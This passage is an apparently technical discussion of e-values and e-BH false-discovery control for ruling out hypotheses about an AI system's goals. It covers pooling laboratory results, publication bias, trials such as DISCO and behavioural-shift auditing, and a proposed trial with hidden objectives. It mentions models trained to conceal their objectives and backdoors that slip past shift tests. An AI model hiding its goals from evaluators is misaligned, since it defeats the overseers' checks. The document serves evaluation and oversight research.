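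| Goals | First list | Second list | Average | Threshold at 5% | Threshold at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on both lists | 160 | 80 | 120 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 only on the first | 160 | 0 | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| 6 only on the second | 0 | 80 | 40 | 72.7 | 36.4 |
| 29 on neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

e-BH rejects no goals at 5%, not even the four that both laboratories rejected, but at 10% it rejects all 11 goals on either list. The evaluator has to choose the pooled level before seeing the lists.

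Agreement between the laboratories is of limited help because the lists do not show whether they reached the same conclusion independently or made the same mistake. The lists also omit how strong the evidence was. If the laboratories had published e-values of 900 and 700 for one of the shared goals, the average of 800 would have been enough by itself to reject that goal at 5%.

### Different goals and follow-up studies

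Laboratories may test different parts of the list. If the second laboratory had tested only 20 of the 40 goals and rejected 10, its compound e-values would be 20/(0.05 × 10) = 40 for the rejected goals, 0 for the other 10 it tested, and 1 for the 20 it did not test. The values still meet the condition for all 40 goals.

If no goal was tested twice, averaging is unnecessary. Li and Zhang show in *A Note on E-values and Multiple Testing* that the evaluator can pool the laboratories' e-values and apply e-BH to the full set. Suppose two laboratories test 20 different goals each and both reject 5 at the 5% level. Each rejected goal then has a compound e-value of 80, which is exactly the threshold for ten rejections out of 40 at that level, so e-BH rejects all ten. But if the second laboratory rejects 10 goals instead, its compound e-values fall to 40, and e-BH rejects nothing at any level below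 about 6.7%.

A follow-up study can strengthen a pooled list. Ignatiadis and colleagues show that the evaluator may select goals after seeing the first results, collect new data on them and multiply their compound e-values by the new e-values. This is valid if each new e-value has an expectation of at most one given the earlier results. In the example with 11 goals, if a third laboratory gets an e-value of only 2 for each goal, the averages double to 240, 160 and 80, and e-BH rejects all 11 at 5%.

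However, compound e-values are not safe for every purpose. In the earlier case, an evaluator meets a 5% FDR limit while rejecting all 40 goals on an exclusive list without looking at any data. The conversion gives every goal a compound e-value of 40/(0.05 × 40) = 20, so the true goal always reaches the threshold of 1/α. Requiring an e-value of at least 1/α therefore does not protect a harmful goal from false rejection. Closed e-BH is also invalid with compound e-values, because it requires the average over the true goals to have an expectation of at most one, and compound e-values only guarantee this for the sum over the true goals divided by K.

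### Taking the union or the overlap of two lists

The simplest way to pool two lists is to reject every goal on either of them. If each list has an FDR of at most α, the union has an FDR of at most 2α. To prove this, let R₁ and R₂ be the numbers of goals on the two lists, V₁ and V₂ the numbers of false rejections among them, and R the number of goals in the union.

1. The union contains at most V₁ + V₂ false rejections.
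2. The union is at least as long as either list, so

 share of false rejections in the union ≤ (V₁ + V₂)/R ≤ V₁/R₁ + V₂/R₂,

 where a term counts as zero if its list is empty.

3. Taking expectations, the FDR of the union is at most α + α = 2α.

The proof makes no assumption about dependence. With more laboratories, the limits add up in the same way, so combining ten lists at 5% guarantees only a 50% limit. For two lists covering the same goals, e-BH on the equally weighted averages at level 2α always rejects exactly the union, which is why all 11 goals survived at 10%. Averaging sometimes works at a slightly lower level, and in that example 9.1% would have been enough.

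Keeping only the rejections that two laboratories share can raise the FDR. Suppose each laboratory always rejects 20 goals. Both wrongly reject the same true goal, and each laboratory's other 19 rejections are correct and not shared. Each laboratory's FDR is 5%, but the only shared rejection is wrong, so the FDR of the shared rejections is 100%. However, if each laboratory's family-wise error rate is at most α, so is that of the shared rejections, because they can include a false rejection only if both laboratories make one.

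### Leaving out weak results

All these guarantees fail if the laboratories leave out weak results. Suppose ten laboratories each test a CoinRun agent that pursues the coin on one level. Missing the coin gives an e-value of 7, and taking it gives 1/3. If all ten publish their results, the product reaches 20 only if the agent misses at least five coins, which has a probability of about 0.2%. If they publish only e-values above one, two misses are enough, and the probability rises to 26%.

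This differs from accumulation bias, where a laboratory uses earlier results to decide whether to run a study. That is allowed because the new study's result is still unknown, but a laboratory may not use a study's own result to decide whether that study counts.

Leaving out empty rejection lists is just as damaging. If all the goal hypotheses are true, a procedure with an FDR of 5% rejects nothing 95% of the time. If laboratories publish only the 5% of lists that have rejections, every published list contains only false rejections.

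A laboratory can also shorten its list of hypotheses after seeing the results. With 40 goals, the Bonferroni threshold is 800, so an e-value of 250 is too small to reject a goal. If the laboratory reports only ten of the goals, the threshold appears to be 200 and the goal appears to be ruled out. Choosing the weights for an average after seeing the results does similar harm.

The laboratories should therefore register their test batteries, hypotheses, weights and error limits before collecting any behaviour. ter Schure and Grünwald recommend choosing studies for a meta-analysis before the investigators know the results, to reduce publication bias. With a public register, the evaluator can also see which results are missing and count each missing e-value as zero in a weighted average. This keeps the guarantee because e-values are never negative. If ten laboratories register with equal weights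 and only one reports, with an e-value of 20, the average is 2.

### What each laboratory should publish

To let others pool its evidence, a laboratory should publish:

- **The system tested.** This means the exact model version, system prompt, tools and sampling settings, and whether the laboratory cleared the memory between episodes.
- **The hypotheses and predictions.** Others need the wording of every goal hypothesis, the behaviour model, and the rivals with the dates on which the laboratory fixed them.
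- **The running e-value of every goal.** A final e-value is enough for some averages, but adjust-then-combine needs the highest value reached. The record should include goals that the laboratory did not reject.
- **The rejection list.** Even an empty list should state the number of goals tested, the procedure and the error limit.
- **Shared material.** The laboratory should identify any prompts, episodes or graders that others also used, since these determine whether an evaluator may multiply.
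- **The reasons for starting and stopping.** These should include any results from other laboratories that influenced either decision.
- **The registration.** The laboratory should link to the original plan and explain every departure from it, including studies that it registered but did not finish.

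## What trials on AI models have found

Researchers have tried e-values on language models, image generators and software agents. Of these trials, the search for behaviour patterns by Madras and colleagues comes closest to testing goals, because AI investigators propose the hypotheses and the method limits the false discovery rate (FDR) across all of them.

### The DeepMind trial

A pattern of behaviour predicts how a model will respond to a whole class of prompts. An investigator that sees an image model produce two orange cats may report that the model prefers orange cats, although two images are far too few to show a preference. The trial measured how often such reports are wrong.

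Two of the five tasks were about text. The investigator had to find out for which dishes a model writes longer recipes in one language than in another, and on which topics it answers without hedging words. The other three were about images: when a model favours one coat colour for cats, when it favours right-handed people, and when it can complete the mirror image of half a pattern. The investigators were Gemini, GPT and Claude models, with 400 to 900 queries to spend on a target model. Madras and colleagues first ran five methods that include no statistical test:

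- **Self-report.** The investigator asks the target to describe its own behaviour.
- **Uniform probing.** The investigator spreads its queries evenly over fixed categories.
- **Repeated-sample probing.** It covers fewer categories but samples each query at least twice.
- **Adaptive red teaming.** It writes small batches of unusual queries, each in the light of earlier responses.
- **Investigator agent.** It keeps a log of everything it has seen, and uses the log to choose queries and write its final hypotheses.

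Nobody has a list of the patterns that exist, so the researchers estimated the FDR by replication. They ran 100 new queries for each reported pattern and calculated a p-value from them. If a pattern does not exist, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of such p-values exceed 0.5. Doubling the number above 0.5 therefore estimates the number of false reports. If an investigator reports eight patterns and three of the new p-values exceed 0.5, the estimated false share is 6/8, or 75%.

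The table gives the average estimated FDR for each method, alone and with e-BH at a limit of 10%.

| Method | Text | Images | Text, with e-BH | Images, with e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% | 67% | 1% | 19% |
| Uniform probing | 70% | 67% | 2% | 7% |
| Repeated-sample probing | 63% | 59% | 2% | 10% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 45% | 51% | 0% | 10% |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 53% | 2% | 10% |

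Madras and colleagues summarise the false discovery rates without e-BH as 40% to 100%, but rates for individual combinations of task and models ranged from 8% to 100%. One false report, generated by an image model about itself, was that it failed on dense patterns and dark backgrounds. The model then passed 99 of 100 new tests of that kind.

Adding e-BH reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. Both conditions had the same total number of queries, so an investigator with e-BH had only half as many for exploring.

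After e-BH was added, estimated false discovery rates (FDRs) exceeded the 10% target only on image tasks. On the handedness task, four of the five methods had estimated FDRs of 17% to 29%, and for three of them the whole 95% confidence interval lay above 10%. The other two image tasks exceeded the target by less. Madras and colleagues suspect that these methods let through some hypotheses too vague to test consistently. e-BH cannot correct for that, because its guarantee assumes valid e-values. A vaguely worded hypothesis about a model's goal would cause the same problem.

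The replications used the same investigator and target models as the original search, so they can catch a chance result but may repeat a systematic mistake, such as a grader misreading left-handed people as right-handed.

### Why e-BH needs the number of hypotheses in advance

An investigator with 900 queries in batches of 30 can test at most 30 hypotheses. To be safe, the investigator must set K = 30 in e-BH from the start. If the investigator then tests only ten, every threshold is three times as high as with K = 10.

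Counting the hypotheses only after testing stops can break the FDR guarantee. Suppose α is 10%, every null hypothesis is true, and the investigator stops at the first rejection. Let the e-value of the k-th hypothesis be 10k with probability 1/(10k) and zero otherwise, which is valid. If the evaluator sets K to the number of hypotheses tested so far, the threshold for a single rejection is also 10k. The chance of a false rejection is then 10% on the first hypothesis, 5% on the second if the investigator gets that far, and so on. With up to 30 hypotheses, the overall chance of a false rejection is about 33%, and so is the FDR. The e-BH proof treats K as a constant, but here a large e-value for a true null hypothesis stops the testing and keeps K small.

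### How DISCO relaxes the requirement

Madras and colleagues propose a method called DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes), which limits what the investigator learns during the search:

1. In each round, the investigator returns to an earlier hypothesis or proposes a new one. A separate model call writes the queries.
2. The system updates the hypothesis's e-value but shows the investigator only the broad range, or bin, that it falls into. The investigator never sees the target's responses.
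3. The system freezes a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a ceiling or it has had a maximum number of rounds. In the trial these were 50 and three.
4. When the queries run out, e-BH runs with the number of hypotheses actually tested.

Once the bins are known, the exact e-value of a true null hypothesis has no further influence on how many hypotheses the investigator tests. Within the bins below the ceiling, the proof can therefore treat that number as a constant. The remaining danger is that a true null hypothesis reaches the ceiling. The bound adds the two parts:

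FDR ≤ αA + MP.

Here A is the largest expected e-value of a true null hypothesis that has stayed below the ceiling, M is the maximum number of hypotheses, and P is the probability that a true null hypothesis reaches the ceiling within the allowed rounds. The evaluator finds A and P by simulation. The simple form of the bound uses one bin below the ceiling, and using finer bins changes A.

Madras and colleagues give values for α = 5% and M = 30. With a ceiling of 200 and cautious bets, A is about 1 and P is 0.00006, so the bound is 5.2%. With a ceiling of 50 and more aggressive bets, A is 0.75 and P is 0.0026, so the bound is about 12%. To guarantee 5%, the evaluator runs e-BH at a level low enough to offset the excess.

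The simulation requires the exact distribution of the p-values under the null hypothesis. If the evaluator knows only that the p-values are valid, Ville's inequality gives the looser bound α + M/ceiling, which is 20% for 30 hypotheses, a ceiling of 200 and α = 5%. DISCO would be less attractive for a goal hypothesis that allows a range of rates, such as "at least 70%", because such a hypothesis does not determine the exact distribution.

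The trial used a version of the bound calculated after each run. This version applies only if no true null hypothesis reached the ceiling. The probability that none did averaged at least about 96% on the text tasks and 98% on the image tasks. The next table gives the average number of reported patterns that replicated at the 5% level.

| Method | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2.4 |
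| Adaptive testing, e-BH with the maximum K | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Adaptive testing, plain threshold of 1/α | 7.9 | 5.9 |

DISCO found over 60% more true patterns than the version with the maximum K, except on the mirror-image task, where both found about one pattern per run. Its estimated FDR was at most 2% on every task. The DISCO figures average two variants, one of which showed the investigator exact e-values and relied on a different argument for its guarantee.

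The plain threshold does not correct for the number of hypotheses, yet its estimated false discovery rate (FDR) was only about 1%. This is probably because the AI investigators proposed mostly real patterns, which left few true null hypotheses to reject by mistake. In a simulation where real effects were sparse, the same rule exceeded its FDR limit. An evaluator testing goals cannot assume that most of the hypotheses are true, because the evaluation is meant to find out how many are.

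### Detecting a change in behaviour

An earlier trial tested whether two versions of a model behave alike. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give both versions the same prompt and score each response, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches which scores are typical of which version, then bets on the next batch. If φ is the network's output for a score, each prompt multiplies the e-value by

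(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / exp(ε).

With ε = 0, the expected factor is one if the two versions have the same distribution of scores. A positive ε allows for small differences. The distance between the distributions is the largest expected gap in φ over all permitted networks. If this distance is at most ε, the expected numerator is at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε).

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. With α = 5% and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

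With a positive ε, two settings produced three false alarms in 24 runs. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce three or more about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a fault. The researchers had to estimate the true distance between the models, so it is uncertain whether these were false alarms.

Such a test could help laboratories decide whether evidence from a model's March version still applies to its June version. Detecting a shift would be a reason not to pool the evidence. Finding no shift would be less informative, because Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which show up only on rare prompts.

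### Testing a claim through its consequences

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that tests broad scientific claims. One language-model agent derives a measurable consequence of the null hypothesis and designs an experiment, and another runs it and reports a p-value. The system converts the p-values to e-values, multiplies them, and stops when the product reaches 1/α or the budget runs out.

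In one example, the claim was that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. A test of protein interactions lowered the e-value to 0.5, and a test of gene expression raised it to 2.67. A third test produced no p-value. A fourth, on rare genetic variants, raised the e-value to 30.8, which was enough to reject the null hypothesis of no regulation at the 5% level.

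Huang and colleagues report that POPPER controlled false rejections across six domains. It performed about as well as nine PhD-level biostatisticians and computational biologists and took a tenth of the time.

POPPER's design is the closest of these to ruling out a goal. An evaluator could derive several predictions from "the system pursues k" and test each in a different setting. POPPER's guarantee requires every prediction to be true whenever the main null hypothesis is true, so the agent proposing the tests must use only predictions that follow from the goal. POPPER also tests one claim at a time, so an evaluator testing 40 goals would still need e-BH or another correction.

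### Calibrating the threshold on known cases

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) tests the null hypothesis that an AI agent's current run will end in a correct answer. A separate model, the verifier, scores the run after each step. The method then estimates how many times more probable the scores so far are in failing runs than in successful ones, and stops the run when this ratio crosses a threshold.

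If the ratio were exact, it would be an e-process and 1/α would be a valid threshold. Because it is an estimate, Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from past runs known to have succeeded. They take the highest ratio reached in each run and choose a threshold that few of these maxima exceed.

The method was tested on six sets of mathematics and general questions, using three agents. The table shows results for one set, HotpotQA, with a deliberately loose false alarm limit of 40%.

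| Rule | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score, threshold set from known runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The second rule missed its limit only slightly here, but it also failed on a set of mathematics problems. On those problems, stopping runs early with E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

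The same repair could work for goals. An evaluator who distrusts a behaviour model could calculate e-values for AI models known to pursue goal k and set the threshold from the maxima of those e-values. With Sadhuka and colleagues' settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 independent known cases, and with fewer the method never rejects. Many episodes from one trained model would not count as independent cases, because they share that model's peculiarities.

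### Estimating how many hypotheses are true

*Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) estimates what share of an agent's decisions were correct when only noisy measurements are available. It assigns each decision two e-values, one against the hypothesis that the decision was correct and one against the hypothesis that it was incorrect.

Cho and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each propose up to 50 changes to speed up NetworkX, a software package for analysing networks. They timed the code before and after each change on newly generated networks, stopping when either e-value reached 100 or after 150 comparisons. With a correct change defined as one that cuts the running time by at least 5%, the estimated lower bound on the share of correct changes was about 15% for Opus, and the estimated upper bound for Haiku was 11%. These bounds hold on average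 rather than with 95% confidence, and each agent made only one series of changes, so the researchers present the result as a case study rather than a rigorous comparison.

Their estimator can be used on a list of goals to estimate K₀, the unknown number of true goal hypotheses in e-BH's FDR limit of αK₀/K. In one simple version, each goal adds 2 minus its e-value, or nothing if its e-value is above 2. The expected total is at least K₀, because a true goal's e-value averages at most one. In the earlier e-BH example with ten goals, only the e-values of 0.9 and 0.2 contribute, giving 1.1 + 1.8 = 2.9. A comparable older estimator by the statistician John Storey gives 4. The estimate can be too low in any one evaluation, so an evaluator should not use it to raise α.

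### What separates these trials from tests of goals

These five papers test hypotheses about how often a model does something, whether two models score alike, whether a scientific relationship exists, whether a run will succeed, and whether a change to some code made it faster. More data of the same kind could settle any of these hypotheses, and none of them is about an objective.

A goal hypothesis also relies on a behaviour model, which replication does not check. If systems with goal k favour that goal less often than the evaluator assumes, repeating the test on new prompts will keep producing the same false rejection, which would count as a verified discovery by the standard of the DeepMind trial.

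The trials show that e-BH can work with hypotheses written by language models and with tests chosen adaptively, but they don't show how often an evaluator would falsely reject a goal.

### A trial with known objectives

To measure false rejections directly, researchers could train models to have chosen objectives and then ask evaluators to rule goals out. AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark from which Madras and colleagues took some of their methods, already tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. A trial for goals would need hidden objectives instead, and might run as follows:

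1. Draw up 40 overlapping objectives, and assign four at random to each model. Every objective is then true of some models and false of others.
2. Train the models, then check in situations that the evaluators will never use that each model pursues its four objectives and none of the other 36. The CoinRun agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin shows why the training reward is not enough.
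3. Use some of the models to estimate the behaviour probabilities, and keep the rest for the trial.
4. Give the remaining models to evaluators who do not know the assignments. They fix their hypotheses, rivals and α, then score shared episodes against all 40 goals.
5. Apply several rules to the same e-values, such as a plain threshold, e-BH and closed e-BH, and compare the rejections with the assignments.

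When estimating the family-wise error rate, the number of models matters more than the number of episodes. If the evaluators made no false rejection in any of 59 models, the researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below 5%. To measure a rate near 5% with a standard error of one percentage point, they would need about 475 models. Small game-playing agents would make this practical, and the researchers could check whether the results also hold for a smaller set of language models.

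An FDR below α would not show that the e-values were valid. With four true goals among 40 candidates and α = 5%, valid e-values keep the FDR of e-BH at or below 0.5%. A measured FDR of 3% would therefore meet the nominal limit but would still reveal a serious fault in the behaviour models. The researchers should also record the final e-value of every true goal. Across 100 AI models with four true goals each, if the e-values are valid, an average of at most 20 of the 400 will be 20 or higher.

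Researchers should record which episodes contributed most to each false rejection and whether lack of skill could explain those episodes. They should report error rates separately for harmful goals, for each training method, and for models trained to conceal their objectives. They should also run simulated agents that follow the behaviour model exactly. If false rejections stay within the limit for the simulated agents but not for the trained ones, the assumed link between goals and behaviour is wrong.
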